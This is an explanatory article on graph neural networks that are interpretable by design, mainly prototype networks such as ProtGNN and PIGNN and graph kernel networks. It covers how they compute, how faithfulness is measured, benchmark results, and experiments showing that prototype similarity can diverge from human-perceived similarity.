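# Prototype networks and graph kernel networks: what their built-in explanations show

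## What makes a graph model "interpretable by design"?

Prototype networks and graph kernel networks are two families of neural network that classify graphs and have built-in explanations. A graph is a set of points (nodes) with links between them (edges), and it can represent a molecule, a protein or a friendship network. Most neural networks for graphs turn the input into vectors, which people can't read, and base their predictions on those vectors. A prototype network instead compares the input with a few learned typical cases, and a graph kernel network compares it with small learned graphs. Because the comparison produces the prediction, looking at it is supposed to show a reader why the network made that prediction.

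### How a network reads a molecule

Nitrobenzene is a ring of six carbon atoms with a nitro group (one nitrogen and two oxygens) attached to one of them. Without its hydrogens, it is a graph of nine nodes (atoms) and nine edges (bonds). In this example, each node has a feature vector that records only its element: (1,0,0) for carbon, (0,1,0) for nitrogen and (0,0,1) for oxygen. Graph classification assigns one label to the whole graph, such as whether the compound causes mutations.

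A graph neural network (GNN) takes such a graph as its input, and the usual operation inside it is message passing. Every node repeatedly collects the vectors of its neighbours and uses them to update its own. Sato (2020), in *A Survey on The Expressive Power of Graph Neural Networks*, gives the general form. A node $v$ starts with its features, $h_v^{(0)} = x_v$, and in round $k$ computes

$$a_v^{(k)} = f_{\text{aggregate}}(\{\!\{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in N(v)\}\!\}), \qquad h_v^{(k)} = f_{\text{update}}(h_v^{(k-1)}, a_v^{(k)}).$$

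$N(v)$ is the set of neighbours of $v$. The double braces mark a multiset, an unordered collection in which elements can repeat.

Suppose the aggregation is a plain sum. After one round, the nitrogen in nitrobenzene has collected (1,0,2), for one carbon and two oxygens. The carbon that holds the nitro group has collected (2,1,0), which distinguishes it from the other five carbons, which have each collected (2,0,0). A second round also distinguishes that carbon's two neighbours in the ring. In general, a node's vector after $k$ rounds captures the structure within $k$ steps of the node (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2018, *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*). A readout function then pools all the node vectors, often by summing them, into one vector $h_G$ for the whole graph, and a classifier predicts the label from $h_G$.

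These vectors are called embeddings. In a trained network, the update also applies learned matrices and nonlinear functions, so after the first round the entries are no longer simple counts like those above. The nitro group may well have affected $h_G$, but no single entry has to represent it.

### Explaining afterwards, or building the explanation in

One response is to leave the network unchanged and apply a post-hoc explainer after training. The explainer looks for the nodes and edges that mattered most to a prediction, for example by masking parts of the input and checking how the output changes. For nitrobenzene, it might return the three atoms of the nitro group.

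*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case against explaining black-box models post hoc. An explanation that agreed with the model everywhere would be the model, and the original would be unnecessary. A post-hoc explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and the reader does not know where. Even an explanation that matches the model's outputs may not describe how the model computes them. Rudin's example is a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data she discusses, so an explainer could reproduce the predictions fairly well with a rule about race, even though the model does not use race.

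She proposes constraining the form of the model so that its explanations are "faithful to what the model actually computes". She argues that this need not reduce accuracy. A list of three rules about age, sex and prior offences predicts re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk score with more than 130 inputs.

That evidence comes from tables whose columns are already meaningful. For a graph of atoms, the useful features must first be computed, and in most graph models a neural network does this. Rudin allows for a spectrum from fully transparent models to models with only light constraints, and the graph models discussed here are some way from the transparent end.

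In *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025) define self-interpretable networks by their architecture, which produces a prediction and its explanation in the same pass, without an external explainer. Such networks are also called "ante-hoc", "inherently interpretable" or "explainable-by-design". The definition covers where an explanation comes from, but not how good it is. Ji and colleagues warn that a built-in layer of contribution scores does not guarantee that the scores are meaningful.

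### Two origins: bird pictures and graph kernels

Prototype networks came to graphs from image recognition. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built ProtoPNet, a network that identifies 200 species of birds by comparing patches of a photograph with learned prototypes, ten for each species. An ordinary image network first turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of vectors, one for each patch. Each prototype is a vector of the same length. The network measures the squared distance $d^2$ from the prototype to every patch, converts it into the similarity

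$$\log\frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \epsilon}$$

with a small constant $\epsilon$, and keeps only the best-matching patch. The score is highest when the distance is zero and sinks towards zero as the distance grows. A final linear layer adds the scores up, with a positive weight where a prototype belongs to the species in question.

People can't read a prototype that exists only as a vector, so Chen and colleagues pause training to replace each prototype with the nearest patch vector from a training image of the same species. After this step, called prototype projection, each prototype can be shown as a patch of a training image. For one test photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the network scored the match between the bird's head and a prototypical head at 6.499 and the match for the wing at 4.392, and these scores went into the sum that decided the species. In this sense, the explanations are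 "actually used during classification", as Chen and colleagues write. Compared with the same image networks without prototypes, accuracy fell by at most 3.5 percentage points, and it rose for two of the six networks they tried.

The scheme relies on Chen and colleagues' inference that if a patch vector lies very close to a prototype vector, the two pieces of image share a concept. The computation guarantees that the vectors are close, but whether a person would see the two pieces as alike depends on the encoder, the part of the network that produced the vectors. ProtGNN, which applied the scheme to graphs, uses a message-passing GNN as its encoder and so relies on the same inference.

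Graph kernels are older than most GNNs. A graph kernel is a function that scores the similarity of two graphs and equals an inner product in some feature space. Each graph has a (possibly very long) list of features, and the kernel multiplies the two lists entry by entry and sums the products. Xu and colleagues describe a standard case, the Weisfeiler-Lehman subtree kernel of 2011. It gives every node a new label that encodes its old label and the multiset of its neighbours' labels, repeats this several times, and uses the counts of all the labels as the feature list. The procedure closely resembles message passing but involves no training.

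Graph kernels are classically used to compare the graphs in a data set with one another. A graph kernel network instead learns a set of small graphs, called graph filters, and compares each part of the input with them. It usually does this with a random walk kernel, which counts the walks that two graphs have in common. The filters are attractive for interpretability because they are already graphs and can be drawn without projection.

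### One form for both

Proszewska and Siddharth (2026), in *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs*, write both families as the same composition of three functions:

$$f_{\text{pred}}(f_{\text{agg}}(f_{\text{sim}}(G))).$$

The similarity function $f_{\text{sim}}$ compares the parts of the input with the learned concepts, which are prototypes in prototype networks and filters in graph kernel networks. With $n$ parts and $m$ concepts, it produces a table of $n \times m$ scores. Then $f_{\text{agg}}$ reduces the table to one number per concept, and $f_{\text{pred}}$ predicts a class from these $m$ numbers.

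For nitrobenzene, the parts could be the neighbourhoods of the nine atoms. If the model had learned two concepts, one resembling a nitro group and one resembling a carbon ring, $f_{\text{sim}}$ would produce a table with nine rows and two columns. The maximum of each column shows whether that concept occurs somewhere in the molecule, while the sum gives some indication of how much of it there is. ProtGNN takes the maximum and predicts with a linear layer. The earlier kernel networks mostly sum or average, and predict with a small multi-layer network.

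Writing the models this way shows that only some stages of each are interpretable by design. In a prototype network, the last two steps are easy to follow, but $f_{\text{sim}}$ contains an entire GNN. A kernel network computes its similarity scores with an explicit formula, but often passes them through a multi-layer predictor, in which a high score for one filter can count for or against a class depending on the other scores.

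### What counts as an explanation, and as a good one

The three-part form produces two kinds of explanation. An instance-level explanation is the part of one input graph that is supposed to have decided the model's prediction for that graph, such as the nitro group in nitrobenzene. A model-level explanation is a pattern that the model is supposed to have learned for the whole task, such as a drawn prototype or a filter. Having one kind does not automatically provide the other. A model may have a convincing nitro group among its filters but barely use it, and the concepts alone do not mark any atoms in a given molecule. Proszewska and Siddharth had to devise a separate procedure to trace the scores back to the nodes.

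Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computes. Researchers cannot observe this directly in a large network, so they test two consequences of it, sufficiency and necessity. An explanation is sufficient if the model makes the same prediction without the rest of the graph, and necessary if removing the explanation changes the prediction. An explanation can easily meet one condition without the other. For example, if a model responds to any nitro group and a molecule has two, highlighting one gives an explanation that is sufficient but not necessary, because the other group still triggers the prediction when the first is removed.

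Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023), in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, turn this into numbers. Let $y$ be the true label, $\hat{y}$ the prediction on the full graph, $\hat{y}^{E}$ the prediction on the explanation alone and $\hat{y}^{C}$ the prediction on everything else. With $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ equal to 1 if the statement holds and 0 if it does not,

$$\text{Fid}^+ = |\mathbb{1}\{\hat{y}=y\} - \mathbb{1}\{\hat{y}^{C}=y\}|, \qquad \text{Fid}^- = |\mathbb{1}\{\hat{y}=y\} - \mathbb{1}\{\hat{y}^{E}=y\}|.$$

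A high average Fid⁺ indicates necessity, and a low average Fid⁻ indicates sufficiency. The formulas register a change between right and wrong, which with only two classes is the same as a change of prediction. A third measure, unfaithfulness, compares the predicted probabilities for the full graph and for the explanation alone; it is zero when they are identical and approaches one as they diverge. (Usage varies: Proszewska and Siddharth gloss "fidelity+" as sufficiency, the reverse of this convention.)

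All such tests share a problem. Three atoms cut out of a molecule are unlike anything in the training data, so the model's output may reflect how unusual they are more than how important they are. Proszewska and Siddharth reduce this problem by sampling. They keep a random half or so of the nodes outside the explanation, and include the explanation to test sufficiency or remove it to test necessity. Their scores therefore measure slightly different things from those of Christiansen and colleagues, although the names are the same.

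### The test data

Four data sets recur in this literature. The sizes below are those that Christiansen and colleagues report.

| Data set | Graphs | Average nodes | What the label depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2motifs | 1,000 | 30.0 | Whether the graph contains a house or a five-node ring |
| BAMultiShapes | 1,000 | 40.0 | Whether it contains exactly two of three motifs: house, wheel, grid |
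| MUTAG | 188 | 17.9 | Whether the compound causes mutations |
| BBBP | 2,039 | 24.0 | Whether the compound crosses the blood-brain barrier |

The two synthetic datasets attach motifs to a random graph. One motif is a house, which is a square with a triangle for a roof. Because the motifs determine the label, they provide a ground-truth explanation to compare with whatever the model highlights. Labels in BAMultiShapes are harder to explain by highlighting. In a graph with a house and a wheel, the house is necessary for the label but not sufficient, and the label also depends on the absence of a grid, which no highlighted subgraph can show.

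For MUTAG, researchers treat nitro groups and carbon rings as the ground truth for explanations. This is an assumption about chemistry. A model could predict well from some other regularity in the 188 molecules, and a faithful explanation would then score badly. The dataset is also so small that Christiansen and colleagues test on only about 19 molecules, and one molecule changes the accuracy by about five points. BBBP has no agreed motif, so researchers can only evaluate its explanations with tests such as sufficiency and necessity.

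Node features also differ between studies. Christiansen and colleagues give every node in the synthetic graphs the number of edges and triangles it belongs to as features. Proszewska and Siddharth leave node features out of these datasets for all but one of their models. This difference matters because a triangle count gives a model information that message passing cannot compute.

### Two graphs that message passing cannot tell apart

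The triangular prism consists of two triangles, with each corner of one joined to the matching corner of the other. It has six nodes and nine edges, and every node has three neighbours. The complete bipartite graph K3,3 has the same counts, but its nodes form two groups of three, and each node is joined to all three nodes in the other group. According to *Expressive Graph Informer Networks* (Simm, Arany and colleagues, 2019), these are the only two graphs of that size and degree. The prism contains two triangles, but K3,3 contains none, because any three of its nodes include two from the same group, which have no edge between them.

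Give all twelve nodes the same feature vector $x$ and run any message-passing GNN on both graphs.

1. In the first round every node, in either graph, receives the multiset $\{\!\{x, x, x\}\!\}$ and combines it with its own $x$. The same function applied to the same arguments gives the same result, so all twelve nodes now hold one common vector $x'$. The second round starts from $x'$ and goes the same way, as does every later round.
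2. The readout receives six copies of one vector from the prism and six copies of the same vector from K3,3. It returns the same $h_G$ for both, and the classifier gives them the same label.

Training the network or adding layers doesn't help, because the argument holds for any weights and any number of layers. Using each node's degree as its feature doesn't help either, because every node has degree three. *k-hop Graph Neural Networks* (2019) proves the general lemma for regular graphs of equal size and degree, and concludes that a standard GNN cannot determine whether a graph is free of triangles.

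The same limit applies to real molecules. Sato gives the example of decalin and bicyclopentyl, which a message-passing network cannot tell apart. Both are C₁₀H₁₈, but decalin has two six-membered rings that share a bond, while bicyclopentyl has two five-membered rings joined by a bond.

*Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) lists known ways around this limitation: networks that operate on tuples of nodes, networks that run on the subgraph around each node, and extra features that encode position or structure. The triangle counts of Christiansen and colleagues are features that encode structure. Every node of the prism lies in one triangle and every node of K3,3 lies in none, so the two graphs differ before any messages are passed.

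Without such help, ProtoPNet's inference that inputs with close embeddings are alike fails for this pair. Suppose a prototype network compares embeddings of whole graphs, and projection has set one of its prototypes to the embedding of the prism. K3,3 is then at distance zero from that prototype and gets the highest possible similarity score. The explanation for K3,3's label would be a drawing of the prism, which has two triangles, although K3,3 has none.

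## How does a prototype network classify a graph?

ProtoPNet compares patches of bird photographs with learned prototypes. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) adapted it to graphs in *ProtGNN*. Their basic network, also called ProtGNN, compares the whole input graph with each prototype. An extended version, ProtGNN+, first selects a part of the input for each prototype and compares only that part. At about the same time, a group at Sapienza University of Rome developed PIGNN, which compares prototypes with single nodes and their surroundings. All three networks predict from similarity scores, but the scores refer to different parts of the input, so a highlighted subgraph means something different in each network.

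### From a graph to a prediction

ProtGNN first uses an encoder, which can be any common message-passing GNN, to turn the input graph into a single embedding $h$.

The next layer, the prototype layer, holds a fixed number of prototypes for each class. Each prototype $p_k$ is a vector of the same length as $h$. The layer compares $h$ with each prototype using ProtoPNet's similarity function, $\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\epsilon}$, where $d^2 = \lVert p_k - h\rVert^2$ and $\epsilon = 0.0001$.

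The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the score finite for a perfect match, which scores $\log 10{,}000$, or about 9.2 (with natural logarithms). The score drops steeply at first and then levels off. It is 2.4 at a squared distance of 0.1, 0.7 at 1 and only 0.1 at 10, so a distant prototype has almost no effect on the prediction.

As in ProtoPNet, a linear layer then computes a weighted sum of the scores for each class. A softmax function converts these sums, called logits, into probabilities.

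Suppose a network has two classes, A and B, with two prototypes each. To keep the arithmetic simple, let every prototype have weight 1 for its own class and weight 0 for the other.

| Prototype | Squared distance from the input | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.1 | 2.40 |
| A2 | 1 | 0.69 |
| B1 | 4 | 0.22 |
| B2 | 4 | 0.22 |

The logits are about 3.09 for A and 0.45 for B, so the probability of A is

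$$\frac{e^{3.09}}{e^{3.09} + e^{0.45}} \approx 0.93.$$

The table shows that the network chose A mainly because the input's embedding lies close to A1, which contributed more than three quarters of A's logit. It doesn't explain why the encoder placed the embedding there.

### How training arranges the prototypes

Prototypes start out as arbitrary vectors, and training has to move them to useful places. The main training loss is cross-entropy, which penalises wrong or hesitant predictions. Zhang and colleagues add three more losses, each with its own weight. Let $f$ be the encoder, $G_i$ a training graph with label $y_i$, $n$ the number of training graphs and $P_c$ the set of prototypes for class $c$. Then

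$$\text{Clst} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \min_{p \in P_{y_i}} \lVert f(G_i) - p\rVert^2, \qquad \text{Sep} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \min_{p \notin P_{y_i}} \lVert f(G_i) - p\rVert^2,$$

$$\text{Div} = \sum_{c} \sum_{\substack{p,q \in P_c \\ p \neq q}} \max\bigl(0,\ \cos(p,q) - s_{\max}\bigr).$$

The cluster loss (Clst) pulls every graph towards the nearest prototype of its own class. If the input in the example belongs to A, it contributes 0.1, its squared distance to A1, to this loss. Moving A2 closer would not reduce the loss, because only the nearest prototype counts. The prototypes of one class can therefore specialise. In a model of mutagenic compounds, for example, one prototype could attract molecules with nitro groups while another attracts molecules with several fused rings.

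The separation loss (Sep) pushes every graph away from the nearest prototype of any other class. It has a minus sign so that a larger distance lowers the total loss, which training minimises. The input in the example contributes −4.

These two losses do not prevent all the prototypes of a class from ending up in the same place. The diversity loss (Div) discourages this by penalising pairs of prototypes from the same class whose cosine similarity exceeds a threshold $s_{\max}$. The threshold allows some similarity because prototypes of the same class may well have something in common.

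All three losses concern distances and angles between vectors, not atoms or bonds. A prototype that minimises them could still lie at a point where the encoder places no actual graph. Zhang and colleagues therefore have to connect a prototype to a piece of the training data before they can draw it.

### Projecting a prototype onto a training subgraph

Projection replaces a prototype of class $c$ with the embedding of the nearest subgraph of any training graph of that class:

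$$p \leftarrow f(S^*), \qquad S^* = \underset{S}{\arg\min}\ \lVert f(S) - p\rVert.$$

The encoder processes each candidate subgraph $S$ as if it were a whole graph. After this step, the prototype can be drawn as the subgraph $S^*$.

In ProtoPNet, projection is a simple search because each photograph has only 49 patches, but even nitrobenzene, a graph with nine atoms, has 101 connected subgraphs (counting each connected set of atoms, with all the bonds between them, as one subgraph). In larger branching graphs, the number can grow exponentially with the number of nodes. Zhang and colleagues therefore use Monte Carlo tree search to explore a promising selection of subgraphs instead of checking them all.

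1. The root of the search tree is a whole training graph. Each step down the tree prunes the current graph by removing nodes along with their edges, and every position in the tree stands for the connected subgraph that remains.
2. The search rewards a subgraph according to how similar its embedding is to the prototype, using the same score as the prototype layer.
3. It records how often it has tried each pruning step and what average reward followed. In later iterations, it favours steps that have led to high rewards, but it also gives some preference to steps it has rarely tried.
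4. A branch ends when pruning reaches the minimum size of five nodes. After 20 iterations, the search returns the best subgraph it has found.

The best subgraph among all the training graphs of the class then supplies the new prototype. With only 20 iterations per graph, the search may miss the nearest subgraph. A nitro group has only three atoms, so because of the size limit, a prototype that responds to nitro groups will normally be drawn with part of the surrounding molecule attached.

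Projection begins after epoch 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and repeats every 50 epochs. Between projections, training continues to change both the prototypes and the encoder, so a prototype vector can move away from the subgraph's embedding, and the embedding itself can change. The drawing and the vector are therefore guaranteed to match exactly only just after a projection.

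### Which part of the input does the network use?

The basic ProtGNN computes $h$ from the whole input graph. After projection, a prototype is the embedding of a small training subgraph, so the network compares an entire molecule with a fragment of another molecule. The same tree search can find the part of the input most similar to a prototype, and a picture can highlight that part. However, the search does not affect the prediction, and in this respect the picture resembles the output of a post-hoc explainer.

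For each prototype, ProtGNN+ uses a trained selector to pick the most similar part of the input graph. The encoder embeds that part, and the prototype layer scores this embedding instead of $h$. Zhang and colleagues call the selector a "conditional subgraph sampling module" because its choice depends on the prototype. It might select nitrobenzene's nitro group with a neighbouring carbon for one prototype and the ring for another.

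The selector is a small neural network. It takes the embeddings of the two nodes an edge connects, together with the prototype, and gives the edge a weight between 0 and 1. Training rewards similarity between the selected part and the prototype, and penalises selections above a certain size. Without that penalty, the selector could keep the whole graph.

Tree search could in principle replace the selector, but it would be slow. With the 2,039 compounds of the BBBP data set, ten prototypes and 20 iterations per search, a single pass through the data would take more than 400,000 iterations, each of which would have to embed new subgraphs. The trained selector needs no search, and Zhang and colleagues give efficiency, along with better interpretability, as a reason for adding it.

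Later descriptions do not always distinguish the two versions. Proszewska and Siddharth describe ProtGNN as sampling subgraphs of the input, embedding them and taking the maximum score for each prototype. The basic 2022 version compares only the whole graph with each prototype, so it has no subgraph scores to aggregate. A result for "ProtGNN" may therefore refer to a model that uses subgraphs in its predictions or to one that does not.

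*Interpretable Prototype-based Graph Information Bottleneck* criticizes whole-graph comparison, arguing that prototypes carrying information from the entire graph tend to include irrelevant substructures or leave out important ones.

### A guarantee for accuracy

Replacing the whole graph with selected subgraphs changes every similarity score, and the prediction could change with them. Zhang and colleagues prove a theorem that rules this out under certain conditions. Let $d^2$ be the squared distance between a prototype and the whole graph, and $\tilde d^2$ the squared distance between the same prototype and the selected subgraph. When the subgraph takes the place of the whole graph, the score falls by

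$$\log\frac{d^2+1}{\tilde d^2+1} + \log\frac{\tilde d^2+\epsilon}{d^2+\epsilon}.$$

The theorem uses a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 to limit how much the distances can change. For the prototypes of the correct class, its assumptions imply that $d^2$ is at most $1-\delta$ and that $\tilde d^2$ is at most $(1+\delta)d^2$. The first term is then no larger than $\log(2-\delta)$, and the second is no larger than $\log(1+\delta)$. Similar assumptions about the other classes keep each of their scores from rising by more than the sum of these two bounds. The theorem also assumes that every class has the same number of prototypes, $m$, and that the linear layer uses weights of 1 and 0, as in the example above.

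Under these assumptions, the correct class loses at most $m\log\bigl((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\bigr)$ from its logit, and any other class gains at most the same amount. The prediction is therefore safe if the correct class leads by at least

$$2m\log\bigl((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\bigr).$$

With five prototypes per class and $\delta = 0.5$, the required lead is $10 \times \log 2.25$, or about 8.1. With two classes, the network would have to give the correct class more than 3,000 times the probability of the other.

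The example with classes A and B does not meet the theorem's conditions. With two prototypes per class, the required lead is 3.2, but A leads by only 2.6. A2 is also at a squared distance of 1 from the input, twice the theorem's maximum of 0.5.

Even a well-trained network may not easily meet the conditions. Suppose all five prototypes of the wrong class are at a squared distance of 4 from the input. To reach a lead of 8.1 with equal scores, all five prototypes of the correct class would have to be within a squared distance of about 0.19. But the cluster loss only pulls one of them close, and the diversity loss pushes them to point in different directions.

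The theorem is about the prediction and doesn't show that a selected subgraph or a drawn prototype corresponds to anything a chemist would recognise. Its proof uses only distances between embeddings, so it would also hold for a selector that picked chemically meaningless fragments, as long as their embeddings met the conditions.

### The original evidence for ProtGNN

Zhang and colleagues trained each model three times and compared it with the same GNN without prototypes. They reported accuracy "on par with the non-interpretable counterparts" for both ProtGNN and ProtGNN+. Three runs are enough to rule out a severe drop in accuracy but too few to tell whether small differences are real, especially on a data set as small as MUTAG.

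The evidence on interpretability came largely from case studies. One used molecules from MUTAG, and another used sentences labelled as positive or negative in sentiment, each converted into a graph whose nodes are words. In these examples, a reader can compare parts of the input with the prototypes they resemble. This illustrates how an explanation is supposed to work, but a few examples can't establish how often the explanations are right. A picture that looks convincing to a chemist may still leave out what the encoder responded to.

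The accuracy claim has held up on molecules but not on every data set. Christiansen and colleagues tested ProtGNN in 2023 with five runs per data set. It reached 85% on BBBP and 82% on MUTAG, within four points of the best self-explainable model they tried. It reached 51% on BA-2motifs, no better than guessing, and 64% on BAMultiShapes, where a version of PIGNN reached 96%.

### PIGNN: a prototype for each node's surroundings

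In *Prototype-Based Interpretable Graph Neural Networks* (2024, first published online in November 2022), Ragno, La Rosa and Capobianco wanted to stay closer to the image networks, in which a prototype stands for a part of the input. The obvious counterpart in a graph to a patch of a photograph is a node together with its neighbourhood.

PIGNN keeps the individual node embeddings instead of pooling them into one vector. The prototype layer compares every node embedding $z_v$ with every prototype $p_j$ and retains the best match for each prototype:

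$$s_j = \max_{v}\ \text{sim}(z_v, p_j).$$

A linear layer then predicts the class from these scores. With two classes and ten prototypes per class, the table for nitrobenzene has nine rows and twenty columns, and the network keeps only the largest number in each column. To classify single nodes, such as papers in a citation network, PIGNN skips the maximum and predicts each node's class directly from its row.

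A node embedding also reflects the node's surroundings, so each prototype stands for a neighbourhood whose radius is the number of message-passing rounds. Ragno and colleagues use three rounds, so with small molecules a part-based network can end up comparing nearly complete molecules. In nitrobenzene, for example, three steps from the nitrogen reach every atom except the carbon at the far end of the ring, and three steps from the carbon that holds the nitro group reach the whole molecule.

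Projection is much simpler in PIGNN than in ProtGNN. PIGNN replaces each prototype with the nearest node embedding from the training graphs of its class, which the encoder has already computed. MUTAG contains only about 3,400 nodes, so the network can check every candidate and needs no tree search. The drawing of a prototype shows the neighbourhood of the selected node. It includes every atom whose features could have influenced the embedding, but doesn't show which of them did.

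| Network | What it compares with a prototype | What the drawing of a prototype shows | Which part of the input produces a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtGNN | Embedding of the whole graph | A training subgraph found by tree search | The whole graph |
| ProtGNN+ | Embedding of a subgraph selected for that prototype | A training subgraph found by tree search | The selected subgraph |
| PIGNN | Embedding of every node, keeping the best match | The neighbourhood of one training node | The neighbourhood of the best-matching node |

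Ragno and colleagues explain a prediction by highlighting only the neighbourhood of the node that best matches a prototype, because the network keeps only the highest similarity score. This is easier to read than colouring every node by its similarity to the prototype, which is how ProtoPNet treats the patches of a photograph. The two methods did about equally well when Ragno and colleagues masked the important nodes and measured the effect on the prediction, but this test only compared two ways of drawing the same explanation. When Christiansen and colleagues later compared PIGNN's highlighted subgraphs with random ones of the same size, the random ones sometimes did just as well.

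### The ProtoPNet and TesNet versions

PIGNN comes in two versions, named after the image networks whose similarity functions and losses they use. In both versions, each training epoch has three phases. The first trains the encoder and the prototypes while the linear layer stays fixed, the second projects the prototypes, and the third trains only the linear layer.

The ProtoPNet version uses squared distances, a logarithmic score, and cluster and separation losses like those of ProtGNN, except that the losses use the nearest node embedding in a graph instead of one embedding for the whole graph. The linear layer starts with a weight of +1 between each prototype and its own class and −0.5 between it and every other class, so similarity to a prototype of B counts against A as well as for B. With these starting weights, the probability of A in the earlier example would rise from 93% to 98%.

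TesNet, an image network from 2021, replaces distance with the inner product $z^\top p / \lVert z\rVert$, which depends on the direction of the node embedding but not on its length. To encourage each prototype to represent a distinct concept, two extra losses control the directions of the prototypes.

Let $P_k$ be the matrix whose rows are the prototypes of class $k$. The entries of $P_k P_k^\top$ are the inner products of all pairs of these prototypes. If every prototype has length 1 and any two are at right angles, the result is the identity matrix $I$. The first loss measures the departure from this ideal:

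$$\text{Orth} = \sum_k \lVert P_k P_k^\top - I\rVert_F^2.$$

The symbol $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ stands for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The second loss compares the subspaces that the prototypes of different classes span. When the rows of $P_k$ are orthonormal, $P_k^\top P_k$ is the matrix that projects a vector onto the subspace of class $k$. TesNet rewards large differences between these matrices:

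$$\text{ClassSep} = -\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sum_{k_1 < k_2} \lVert P_{k_1}^\top P_{k_1} - P_{k_2}^\top P_{k_2}\rVert_F.$$

ProtGNN's diversity loss penalises prototypes only when their directions are too similar. Orth goes further and pushes all the prototypes of a class towards right angles with one another. That suits a class with many distinct patterns, but a class may have only one pattern that matters.

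*BA-2motifs* is such a case, because one motif determines each label. The thesis *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024), which presents PIGNN again and examines its design choices, reports the following mean accuracies over 15 runs. The rows are three standard GNN encoders. To combine the vectors of a node's neighbours, GCN averages them, GAT learns a weight for each neighbour, and GIN adds them.

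| Encoder | Without prototypes | With TesNet losses | With ProtoPNet's reduced set of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 87.2% | 59.0% | 99.4% |
| GAT | 51.2% | 50.1% | 83.3% |
| GIN | 99.5% | 99.8% | 98.9% |

With GCN, the choice of losses changes the accuracy by 40 points. The thesis suggests that the additional constraints can leave training stuck in a poor solution when a single motif decides the label. But the TesNet losses did better on Tree-Grid, where the network must recognise which nodes of a large graph belong to grids, with 98.7% accuracy against 82.4% for the reduced set.

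Ragno and colleagues claim that prototype layers generally match or improve on the accuracy of the plain GNN. This holds for most of the combinations they tried. On MUTAG, for instance, GIN's accuracy rose from 82.5% to 85.5% with TesNet prototypes, though the standard deviations were 7.5 and 3.5 points, so the gain could be chance. But the results for GCN and GAT show that a prototype layer can also greatly reduce accuracy if its losses do not suit the data.

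ProtGNN's failure on BA-2motifs may be partly due to a weak encoder, since the table shows that GAT does no better than chance there even without prototypes. Pooling may also be partly responsible. In a graph with 30 nodes, a five-node motif contributes only a small share of the pooled embedding, whereas PIGNN can base its score on the single node whose embedding best captures the motif. None of these experiments separates the two effects.

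Ragno and colleagues also compared the designs on citation networks, where the task is to assign each paper to a subject. The thesis gives the results for the TesNet version.

| Network | Citeseer | Cora | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN without prototypes | 73.6% | 79.1% | 74.5% |
| PIGNN (TesNet losses) | 70.7% | 78.7% | 76.8% |
| ProtGNN | 53.1% | 59.7% | 75.9% |

ProtGNN scores about 20 points below the plain GCN on Citeseer and Cora. The designers of the competing network ran this comparison and may not have tuned ProtGNN as carefully as their own network, but their results, like those of Christiansen and colleagues, show that ProtGNN's accuracy depends heavily on the data.

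### Choosing and reading PIGNN's prototypes

Image networks normally start with an encoder already trained on a large collection of photographs. Ragno and colleagues tried this with graphs and found no benefit. Training the encoder first on the same data set gave slightly lower accuracy than training everything together from scratch, and training it first on another data set lowered accuracy further. They suggest that the molecules in different data sets may have too little in common for the learned features to carry over.

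There is no generally good number of prototypes either. Ragno and colleagues tried 5, 10 and 15 per class on four data sets and saw no consistent pattern. They recommend adjusting the number after looking at the drawings. On Tree-Grid, the drawings for nodes outside a grid showed various tree shapes, while those for nodes inside a grid all showed much the same 3 × 3 pattern. The orthogonality loss had not prevented these duplicates. The thesis attributes them to the very similar surroundings of grid nodes in the data and proposes using fewer prototypes.

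The drawings are also meant to help explain errors. In one Tree-Grid example, PIGNN wrongly classified a node as part of a grid because the node had a similarity of 0.7 to a grid prototype. Ragno and colleagues attribute this to the node's many neighbours, which made it resemble a grid node. The thesis attributes what appears to be the same error, with the same score, to the network detecting a grid pattern in part of the input. Either explanation fits the score, which shows which prototype caused the mistake but not what property the node and the prototype share.

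## Why might a prototype not match a meaningful substructure?

A drawn prototype can mislead a reader in two ways. It can be unfaithful to the model, for example by showing a nitro group when the similarity score depends mainly on the size of the molecule. It can also be accurate but meaningless to a chemist. For example, the network might respond to a side chain that happens to be common among the mutagenic compounds in the training data but has nothing to do with mutations.

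Readers can't judge whether a drawing is faithful by its appearance alone, because it may show a familiar nitro group when the network responds to something else, or an odd-looking fragment that is exactly what the network responds to.

Christiansen and colleagues suggest that explanations become unfaithful when a network translates its prototypes into nodes and edges. The similarity scores produce the prediction, so an explanation that uses those scores is faithful by construction. But people need to see a subgraph, and the mapping from prototypes to subgraphs is "usually inexact". They leave open whether the prototypes themselves are interpretable.

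### Similar vectors, dissimilar inputs

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) used ProtoPNet to test whether inputs with close embeddings are alike. They argue that the network's explanations make sense only if patches the network scores as similar also look similar to a person, and vice versa. They designed one experiment for each direction.

In the experiment with crafted noise, Hoffmann and colleagues trained ProtoPNets with three different image encoders and chose photographs that the networks classified correctly. For a prototype that matched a bird's head, for instance, they searched for small pixel changes that would lower the match at the head and raise it somewhere else. No pixel value could change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is too little for people to notice. In one example, the head prototype then matched the bird's stomach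 more strongly than it had originally matched the head, and the network still classified the species correctly.

This was tested on 200 correctly classified photographs by trying to move each of the five best-matching prototypes to a different patch. At least one of the five moved in 99.5% of the photographs for one encoder and 93.0% for another. Training the networks on perturbed photographs reduced these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but also lowered ordinary accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

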